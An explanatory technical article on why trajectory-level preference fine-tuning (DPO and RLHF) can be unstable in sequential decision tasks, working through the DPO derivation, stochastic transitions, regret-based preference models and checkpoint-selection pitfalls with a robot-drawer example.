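# Why trajectory-level preference fine-tuning (DPO and RLHF) can be unstable in sequential decision problems

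## What is trajectory-level preference fine-tuning, and what counts as instability?

Trajectory-level preference fine-tuning adjusts a trained policy using comparisons between whole attempts at a task. A policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation; it might steer a car, move a robot arm or click through a website. A person or an automated scoring system picks the better of two attempts, and training raises the probability of its actions relative to those in the worse one. The two best-known methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), became standard for language models that give one answer to one prompt. An attempt at a longer task may contain dozens or hundreds of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and a single label covers all of them.

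### Sequential decisions

In a sequential decision problem, the policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, a network with weights $\theta$, receives a state $s_t$ at each step $t$ and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with transition probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and gives a numerical reward $r_t$. The attempt ends after $T$ steps, where $T$ is the horizon. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$, any contiguous part of it is a segment, and the sum of the rewards is the return.

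For example, a robot arm might have 50 steps to open a drawer. The state consists of the joint angles, the gripper's position and how far the drawer is open. An action is a small movement of the arm plus a command to open or close the gripper. Physics determines the transitions, including the chance that the gripper slips. The reward is 1 at the last step if the drawer is open, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we have recorded two attempts. In attempt A, the gripper misses the handle at step 15, backs off, catches it on the second try and opens the drawer by step 47. In attempt B, the gripper grasps the handle cleanly at step 15 and pulls, but slips off at step 41, and the drawer stays shut. Anyone comparing the two by outcome prefers A, although B went better for most of its length.

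### Models that learn from recordings

Trial and error with real robots is slow and breaks things, so a lot of work starts from recordings. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts in the environment during training. An offline sequence model does this by learning to predict the next action from the history, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the standard example and builds on the GPT architecture.

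Each time step enters a Decision Transformer as three tokens: a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end,

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

The network receives the last $K$ steps, so $3K$ tokens, and predicts $a_t$ from everything up to and including $s_t$. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for most of their Atari games and to 50 for Pong. Where the actions are discrete, the loss is the cross-entropy, that is, the negative log-probability of the recorded action. Where they are continuous, as with a robot arm, it is the squared error

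$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DT}}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{t}\big\lVert a_t-f_\theta(\hat R_{\le t},\,s_{\le t},\,a_{<t})\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the predicted action and the sum runs over the $K$ steps in the window. Every recorded action is a target in its own right.

At test time the future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a target return, which would be 1 for the drawer. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received and feeds the remainder back in as the new target. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that 1 is the natural target when success is all or nothing, but that the choice is less obvious when final rewards take many values.

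They also observe that with an all-or-nothing reward, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful recording and 0 at every step of a failed one, so it only marks which recordings were good. A Decision Transformer trained with this reward therefore also works from one label per trajectory, but it takes the label as an input, and its loss still gives each step its own target action. Trajectory-level preference training uses the label in the loss instead, without a target for any step.

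DPO and RLHF both require action probabilities, but a network trained to minimise squared error outputs a single action. A simple way to get probabilities is to treat that action as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The squared error is then the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action, up to a scale factor and a constant.

Language-model agents are the same kind of object. In the set-up that Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, use for household, shopping and database tasks, a state is a text description of the environment and an action is a text command. Their models first learn to copy an expert by minimising

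$$-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid s^*_t,u,\tau^*_{<t}),$$

where $u$ is the task instruction, $\tau^*_{<t}$ is the history so far and the asterisk marks the expert's data. Apart from the missing return-to-go, this is the Decision Transformer loss for discrete actions. One ambiguity needs settling. A command consists of several tokens, and some theoretical work counts each token as an action. In what follows a step of an agent is one whole command, unless the text mentions tokens.

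Driving models fit the pattern too. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they first learn to imitate expert drivers, by regression on waypoints or by cross-entropy on action or trajectory tokens. Developers then refine them with preference pairs, rewards or a stronger teacher model. But in this literature, "trajectory" often means the path that the model plans from a single observation. The model plans this whole path before anything on the road can respond, so two such plans for the same observation are much more like two answers to one prompt than like attempts A and B at the drawer.

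### From comparisons to a loss

Both preference methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts hidden quality into the probability of winning a comparison. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a strength $p_i>0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i=e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

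Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an item's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every item's score doesn't change these probabilities.

The natural score for a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its step rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they scaled the approach to deep networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip in each pair. The clips generally began in different states, which they acknowledged makes the judgements harder to interpret. Some earlier work had asked people to compare whole trajectories.

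RLHF has two stages. The first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, to the comparisons:

$$\mathcal L_R(\phi)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y^w,y^l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w)-r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred answer, $y^l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb E$ the average over the dataset $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs. The second stage searches for a policy with high reward that stays near its starting point:

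$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

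RLHF procedures differ in where their data come from. For language models, the second stage usually samples new answers from the policy as it changes. Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting new comparisons while the policy learned, and they used no reference policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes an offline version, which starts with a fixed set of trajectories that have no rewards, plus human labels on some pairs of segments. The fitted reward model scores the recorded steps, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains a policy on them. That policy gets no feedback on what its new actions lead to.

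DPO does away with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the second-stage objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and since both answers belong to the same prompt, the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

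$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y^w)-\ell_\theta(y^l)]\big)\big],\qquad \ell_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The average again runs over the labelled pairs. The log-ratio of an answer, $\ell_\theta(y)$, is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if it has become less probable. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Training usually begins with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows. In the standard form, the pairs stay fixed and the policy generates nothing during training. By the exact solution above, the ideal margin is the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ permits a large move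 away from the reference policy.

### The same loss at three scales

The probability that a policy gives to a series of actions is a product over steps, so its log-ratio is a sum. Writing $z$ for whatever item the label compares,

$$\ell_\theta(z)=\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in z}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(z^w)-\ell_\theta(z^l)]\big)\big].$$

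The transition probabilities cancel in the log-ratio because both policies act in the same environment. The scales differ in how many steps $z$ contains.

| Scale | Example in the drawer task | Action terms in the margin | What the two items share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Close the gripper now, or move nearer first | 2 | The state |
| Segment | Two ten-step attempts at grasping the handle | 20 | The starting state, in some studies |
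| Whole trajectory | Attempts A and B | 100 | Usually no more than the initial state |

At the smallest scale, *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) applies DPO to a preferred and a rejected action in the same state. Gao and colleagues apply it to segments, pairing a group of expert actions with an equally long group that the reference policy produced from the same point. They also apply it to whole trajectories, pairing each expert trajectory with a worse one from the reference policy. All their pairs come from a single round of exploration before training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the whole-trajectory form for language models, treating each token as a step and assuming that both trajectories begin in the same state.

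The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the length of the trajectory. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the margin has reached 10, so that the policy's implied probability for the correct preference is 73%. If the items are single actions, the odds of the preferred action against the rejected one have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If they are fifty-step trajectories, a factor of 1.22 at each pair of steps produces the same margin. Papers also differ in whether they sum or average log-probabilities over turns. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on web agents, uses the mean, which for two fifty-step trajectories amounts to dividing $\beta$ by fifty. A value of $\beta$ copied from a paper that uses the other convention will therefore have a different effect.

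The name of a loss does not reliably indicate the scale of its comparisons. The "step-level" loss that Gao and colleagues adopt from earlier work compares long segments, each running from a decision point to the end of the episode. *RoDiF* (2026), on control policies that generate actions by diffusion, starts from one label per pair of trajectories but makes a separate comparison at every step, assuming that each step of the winner is likely better than the matching step of the loser. In the drawer example, that assumption ranks A's missed grasp at step 15 above B's clean one. Describing such an experiment therefore requires stating both what the rater compared and how many steps the loss added together before applying $\sigma$.

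### What counts as unstable

The word "stable" has several meanings in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" and DPO "stable", but their setting has one prompt and one answer. Gao and colleagues also call the trajectory-level signal stable, meaning that it has low variance, but they criticize it for obscuring which steps deserve credit. It is more useful to define instability by things an experimenter can observe, four of which matter here.

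The most dramatic form of instability is a return that rises and then collapses while training continues. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, recorded a clear case in a simulated moon lander. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, on a fixed set of human flights, then used it with a planner to fly the lander. In one run, the smoothed return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the model's loss on held-out data kept improving. This shows that an improving loss cannot rule out a collapse, but the study used no preference labels, so it is not evidence about DPO.

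A fall in the probability of the preferred actions, by contrast, is visible without running the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected trajectories, and a margin of 5 can come from +2 and −3 or from −3 and −8. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the policy has become about twenty times less likely to produce the preferred behaviour, a fall known as likelihood displacement. A mild fall may not reduce the return, so it is a warning sign rather than proof of failure.

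Training can also be unstable across random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its data. If two runs with the same data and settings end far apart, neither result alone is good evidence about the method. This happened with the moon lander, where the return rose throughout with another seed. However, some of the spread between runs is only measurement noise. Smolyanskiy and Shock flew 20 episodes per checkpoint, with a standard deviation of roughly 80 to 120 points between episodes, so each average is uncertain by about 18 to 27 points. They smoothed over seven checkpoints for that reason.

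The last sign is strong sensitivity to settings such as $\beta$, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Every method has bad settings, but they become a problem when the good range is narrow or changes from task to task, because finding it then takes many trial runs. Sources can even disagree about the direction of a setting's effect. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), on language models, attributes drift away from the reference policy to a large $\beta$ or noisy labels, whereas in the objective above a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily. Perhaps a large $\beta$ leads to drift because it also scales the early updates, but the paper's short account does not settle this.

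Instability is different from poor performance. If the recordings contain few good grasps, a method can climb smoothly to 55% success at opening the drawer and stay there, with every seed and any sensible $\beta$, which makes it stable but mediocre. In an extreme case, one offline algorithm in the robot experiments of Omori and colleagues scored zero on a pick-and-place task with every seed. The distinction matters in practice because better data may improve a mediocre method, while an unstable one may already have reached a good policy during training and lost it.

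### How the best checkpoint hides a collapse

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. Many papers evaluate a series of checkpoints and report the highest score, which can hide a collapse. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, reports scores from both the best and the last checkpoints. One offline reinforcement learning method closed a dishwasher in 97.0% of attempts at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs, but in only 27.2% over the last five checkpoints.

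On drawer opening, the same method scored 90.7% at its best and 78.7% at the end. This gap is harder to interpret, because the highest of about twenty noisy scores is too high on average even if nothing changes during training. With 100 episodes per checkpoint and a constant true success rate of 79%, chance alone would raise the best score by about seven or eight points, if the errors are independent. That is more than half of the twelve-point gap, but far less than the seventy-point gap on the dishwasher, which Zhang and colleagues attribute in part to a real decline late in training. The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. On moving a single plate, one imitation method led another by 70.0% to 67.3% at the peak but trailed it by 60.1% to 61.7% at the end.

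Papers differ in which score they use to compare methods. *Boosting Continuous Control with Consistency Policy* (2023) lists both best and final scores and compares methods by their best, noting that the two mostly agree unless unstable training leads to a late collapse. The choice of score matters in those cases. *FlowQ* (2025) prefers a running average at the end of training, arguing that a single best result is not a robust indicator.

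Developers can legitimately pick the best checkpoint if they test each one in the environment and then measure the winner on fresh episodes. They can't do this with recordings alone. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics computed from the model and the logged data for one that would predict the collapse of their moon lander. None passed their significance test, and the most promising statistic failed on new runs.

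## Which assumptions behind DPO fail when the compared items are trajectories?

The normalising constant in DPO's derivation always cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. For two trajectories, it cancels only if both start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the environment is deterministic. If any of these conditions fails, minimising the DPO loss can produce a different policy from the one the loss was designed to find.

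### The constant for a single prompt

The derivation given earlier took the exact solution $\pi^*$ for granted. It follows from rewriting the objective of RLHF's second stage, for one prompt $x$, as

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The constant $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ sums over every possible answer, so computing it is infeasible for a language model. However, it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

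The derivation also assumes that the policy has full control over $y$. A language model writes every token of its answer, so its probabilities can be set to produce any distribution over answers. A robot policy chooses only the actions in a trajectory, and physics determines the states.

The trajectory-level DPO loss ignores this. It puts a whole trajectory in place of $y$, and the transition probabilities cancel in the log-ratio, as noted earlier. But the exact solution would make a trajectory more likely whenever its return is high, including trajectories in which the gripper happens not to slip. To match that distribution, a policy would have to change the odds of slipping. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, warn that the resulting algorithm "does not always lead to the optimal policy", and they work out when it does.

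### The derivation over many steps

A sound derivation goes one decision at a time. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total obtainable from state $s$ to the end of the task, counting rewards minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total once the policy has taken action $a$. Each state then poses a small one-prompt problem with $Q^*$ as the reward, and the solution has the familiar form:

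$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{[Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)]/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

So every state has its own normalising constant, and $V^*(s)$ is $\beta$ times its logarithm. Taking logs gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$.

Now suppose the transitions are deterministic. Then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the reward at step $t$ is

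$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

When we add up the steps, $V^*(s_2)$ appears with a minus sign at step 1 and a plus sign at step 2. Every later value cancels in the same way until only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\beta\,\ell^*(\tau)+V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_{T+1}),$$

where $\ell^*(\tau)$ is the trajectory's log-ratio under the optimal policy. Nothing more can be earned once the task is over, so $V^*(s_{T+1})=0$. If both trajectories began in the same state, $V^*(s_1)$ cancels in the comparison, and the trajectory-level DPO loss follows exactly.

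*From r to Q\** (Rafailov et al.) makes essentially this argument. It also proves that log-ratios can represent any reward function, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Trajectory-level DPO can therefore find the best policy for any step-by-step reward, provided that both trajectories in each pair start in the same state and end in a terminal one. In the paper, each step is a token and the next state is the old text plus that token, so transitions are deterministic. The paper also suggests training web-browsing agents on full trajectories, where the derivation holds only to the extent that websites respond predictably.

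Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. They conclude that the normalising constant cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the current state. However, they use the single-turn formula, which has the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ in the exponent. The multi-step solution instead has $Q^*(s,a)$, which includes the next state's constant and so supplies the term needed for cancellation. Shi, Yuan and colleagues' method penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. This leaves one constant for the whole problem, which they remove by also normalising for trajectory length. They describe the resulting loss as a good approximation, but concede that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn environments generally.

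### Different starts and unfinished segments

If the two trajectories start in different states, the difference $V^*(s_1^w)-V^*(s_1^l)$ affects which one the rater prefers, but the DPO loss has no term for it. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until a drawer is open. One attempt starts with the drawer ajar and takes 10 steps, and another starts with it shut and takes 13. Each falls equally short of the best possible result from its own start, so the correct margin is zero. But a rater who judges by return prefers the shorter attempt 95% of the time, so the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the margin equals 3. Training will then reinforce whatever the robot did after an easy start and suppress whatever it did after a hard one, including good actions.

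A reward model fitted to sums of rewards does not have this problem, because its loss compares returns directly and contains no values that need to cancel. Christiano and colleagues could therefore use clips that began in different states, even though such clips would violate DPO's assumptions.

A similar difficulty arises when segments end in different states. Suppose one ten-step attempt at grasping the drawer handle ends with a firm grip and another ends with the gripper in mid-air. Neither has opened the drawer, so both have a return of zero, and labels based on summed rewards would favour either one with equal probability. The firm grip is worth more only because of what can happen next. $V^*$ at the end of the segment measures this value, and it is not zero when the task is unfinished. Raters would surely favour the firm grip, which suggests that they do not simply add up rewards.

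### How well DPO does when the conditions hold

Mathematics with a code interpreter comes close to the ideal case, because a language model writes Python, reads the output and continues, and the same code nearly always produces the same output. Xiong and colleagues compared whole trajectories that answered the same question and labelled them by checking the final answer. They sampled new pairs as the policy improved instead of using a fixed dataset. They excluded the interpreter's output from the log-probabilities, whereas some earlier work had included it and so trained the model on text it did not write. Training raised the accuracy of a supervised seven-billion-parameter model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

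Satisfying the conditions does not make DPO as good as RLHF, however. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound how far each method falls short of the best policy after $n$ comparisons. Their multi-step analysis covers deterministic transitions, a shared initial state and labels that follow discounted returns. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The frequencies with which the policy visits state-action pairs follow a log-linear model with $d_M$ features. Leaving out the cost of the penalty, factors for data coverage and minor terms, the errors scale as

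$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_M}{\beta n}.$$

A larger $\beta$ shrinks the DPO error but holds the policy closer to the reference. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_M/n}$ gives the best compromise, and the DPO error then also scales as $\sqrt{d_M/n}$. If describing good behaviour takes a hundred times as many features as describing the goal, the DPO error is about ten times what it would be if both took the same number, up to constants. Such a gap in features is plausible for a robot, since an open drawer is much simpler to describe than the arm movements that open it.

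Two features of Nika and colleagues' analysis limit how well it applies to practice. Its DPO loss sums log-ratios of visit frequencies, whereas practitioners sum log-ratios of action probabilities. It also assumes an oracle that solves every optimisation exactly, including RLHF's search for a policy, which takes trial and error on a real system. In their one-prompt analysis, DPO can do better than RLHF if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, because RLHF then keeps an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can reduce its own by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow. They leave random transitions as an open question.

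### What randomness leaves behind

When transitions are random, $Q^*$ contains an average over next states, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\mathbb E[V^*(s_{t+1})]$. The recording contains only the state that actually came up. The values no longer cancel exactly, and Xiong and colleagues show what remains:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\beta\,\ell^*(\tau)+V^*(s_1)+C(\tau),\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

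The remainder $C(\tau)$ measures luck in the environment's transitions. It is positive if they went better than average for the policy and negative if they went worse. With probability at least 0.9, its absolute value stays below four times the square root of the summed variances of its terms. For example, if each of 49 transitions shifts the value by a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the bound is 2.8. The typical size of the remainder grows with the square root of the trajectory's length.

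Although $C$ averages to zero, it still biases the comparison in a large dataset because it enters inside the logistic function $\sigma$, which is nonlinear. The average of $\sigma(m+C)$ generally differs from $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is $\beta$ times the correct margin. In a single choice, luck that is symmetric around zero only pulls the learned margin towards zero, but asymmetric luck can reverse the margin's sign.

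### A rare, large loss

Suppose pulling the drawer gently always returns 1. Yanking it is quicker and returns 2 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the handle breaks and the return is −20. Yanking returns $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$ on average, so it is the worse action. Let $\beta=1$, let the reference policy choose each action half the time, and let the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model on returns.

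The correct policy weights the gentle pull by $e^{1}\approx2.72$ and the yank by $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$, so it yanks with probability $0.82/3.54\approx0.23$. DPO instead trains on the preference labels. The yank beats the gentle pull with probability $\sigma(2-1)\approx0.73$ when the handle holds and $\sigma(-21)$, practically zero, when it breaks. Overall, it wins $0.9\times0.73\approx0.66$ of the comparisons. Because the actions are the same whether or not the handle breaks, one margin has to fit both cases, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of that margin equals 0.66. With an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, this is also the trained policy's probability of yanking. Pairs in which both trajectories took the same action always have a margin of zero, so they contribute no gradient.

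Training therefore lowers the policy's expected return from 0.40, the reference policy's value, to 0.21, even though the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.64. The correct policy would have an expected return of 0.72.

Changing the size of the loss shows why this happens.

| Return when the handle breaks | Average return of yanking | Probability of yanking after DPO | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
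| −2 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| −20 | −0.2 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| −200 | −18.2 | 0.66 | 0.000000005 |

The logistic curve is almost flat at its lower end, so a trajectory that breaks the handle loses the comparison whether the break lowers its return by 2 points or 200, and either result counts as one loss. DPO matches how often yanking the handle wins, but the expected return also depends on how much it loses by.

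More data does not correct the estimate of 0.66. Increasing the number of comparisons between the two actions from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.05 to about 0.005, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value. The problem is bias, so every random seed would give the same result. An experimenter might still take it for instability, because the return falls while the loss improves. The problem is worse at smaller values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO policy yanks 99.9% of the time and the expected return drops to −0.20, although the correct policy would almost never yank.

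The remainder $C$ accounts for the whole error. It is $2-(-0.2)=2.2$ when the handle holds and $-20-(-0.2)=-19.8$ when it breaks. Adding it to the correct margin of −1.2 gives 1 and −21, the differences in return that generated the labels. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose training a value network, estimating $C$ by sampling, and including it in the loss as a margin that varies from pair to pair. They did not implement this proposal, which would give up much of DPO's appeal by requiring a value network. They also remark that it makes the distinction between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning less clear.

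RLHF avoids the bias in principle, because its reward model can score a broken handle separately from an open drawer, and its second stage averages over how often each occurs. But the labels still give little information about how bad the break is. To rank the actions correctly, the reward model must score the break below −8, nine points worse than the gentle pull. At that gap, the break would win about one comparison in 8,100, and at the true gap of 21, about one in 1.3 billion. In either case, a few hundred comparisons will almost certainly include no wins for the break. A Decision Transformer also handles luck poorly. Given a target return of 2, it copies the recordings that earned that return, and in all of them the robot yanked the handle.

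### Labels that judge decisions

All of this assumes that raters respond to what happened. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the expected return given up by not acting optimally:

$$\mathrm{regret}(z)=\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in z}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

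In this model, a rater prefers $z$ to $z'$ with probability $\sigma(\mathrm{regret}(z')-\mathrm{regret}(z))$. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the ordinary optimal values, with no penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

One of their examples compares two segments in which a car speeds toward a brick wall. In the first, the crash is unavoidable but has not yet happened, so no reward has been lost. In the second, the driver swerves out of danger but scrapes the wall, losing a little reward. The first segment has the higher total reward, but the second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it. Regret also accounts for the unfinished grasp at the drawer, because $Q^*$ includes the later reward that a firm grip makes possible.

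Regret-based and return-based preference models give identical preferences when transitions are deterministic and the trajectories share a start state and end in terminal states. The return-based derivation of DPO needs these same conditions. Outside them, the two models differ. Knox and colleagues give the example of a winning lottery ticket, which has a high return but also a high regret.

At the optimum, $\beta$ times a trajectory's log-ratio is the sum of $Q^*-V^*$ over its steps, whether or not the transitions are random. This sum is the negative of the trajectory's regret under the penalized objective. If the labels follow the regret model, with regret measured this way, there is no starting value, final value or luck term left to cancel. In the drawer example, a rater who knew the odds would judge the yank 1.2 points worse than the gentle pull whatever the outcome, and would prefer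 it with probability $\sigma(-1.2)\approx0.23$. Training on those labels with the same DPO loss produces the correct policy.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build a method on this fact, known as CPL. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, with a weight $\alpha$ on that bonus. Its optimal policy satisfies $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where the advantage $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ is the negative of one step's regret. Hence $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Replacing each advantage in the regret model by this logarithm, and $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, gives

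$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{z^w}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{z^l}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma\le1$ gives later steps less weight. One could instead train a network to output advantages and derive a policy from it, but the advantages would have to satisfy $\int e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\,da=1$ in every state, which is hard to enforce. A policy's probabilities add up to one automatically.

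Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited preferences from the regret model, and they present it as applicable to any Markov decision process, deterministic or stochastic. With finite data, several policies can reach the same lowest loss. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reference policy, which turns $\alpha\log\pi$ into $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is then the trajectory-level DPO loss. This loss can therefore be justified by assuming that labels follow returns, which requires the conditions on starts, ends and randomness, or by assuming that they follow regret, which avoids those conditions but relies heavily on assumptions about how raters judge trajectories.

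*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects to using regret in this way because CPL-style training treats every segment as though an optimal policy had produced it. Two policies may take the same action in the same state and get different results because one of them acts badly afterwards. A learner that has no record of which policy was acting will attribute the difference to the environment. The paper proposes labeling each segment with the policy that generated it. *A Regret Minimization Framework* replies that random transitions cannot cause this confusion in a deterministic environment, and argues that regret is still the better model there because learning with it takes fewer comparisons.

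### Whether raters judge decisions

Most of the evidence that people's preferences follow regret comes from tasks without luck. In the deterministic grid world that Knox and colleagues used, regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did, which supports the idea that people consider where a segment leads. But because no outcome depended on luck, the data cannot show whether people would excuse an unlucky one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

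A later experiment separates the two possibilities. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regret from the change in expected return, which is the reward collected in a segment plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. The two differ by the kind of luck that $C$ measures. Participants compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid where each tunnel led to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the goal and a poor one close to it. Ten people per condition answered one of three questions. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question of which path reflected better decision-making was meant to bring out regret, and the question of which path they would prefer to start with was meant to include the outcome.

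Neither steering question shifted answers significantly towards its intended model, and the one aimed at outcomes shifted them significantly towards regret instead. The groups were too small to show much about which model people follow by default, but the result does suggest that rewording the question is a weak way to influence which one they follow. In the deterministic version of the task, though, showing people each segment's regret moved their choices towards the regret model, and so did training them to calculate it. The training did not carry over to a second game, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

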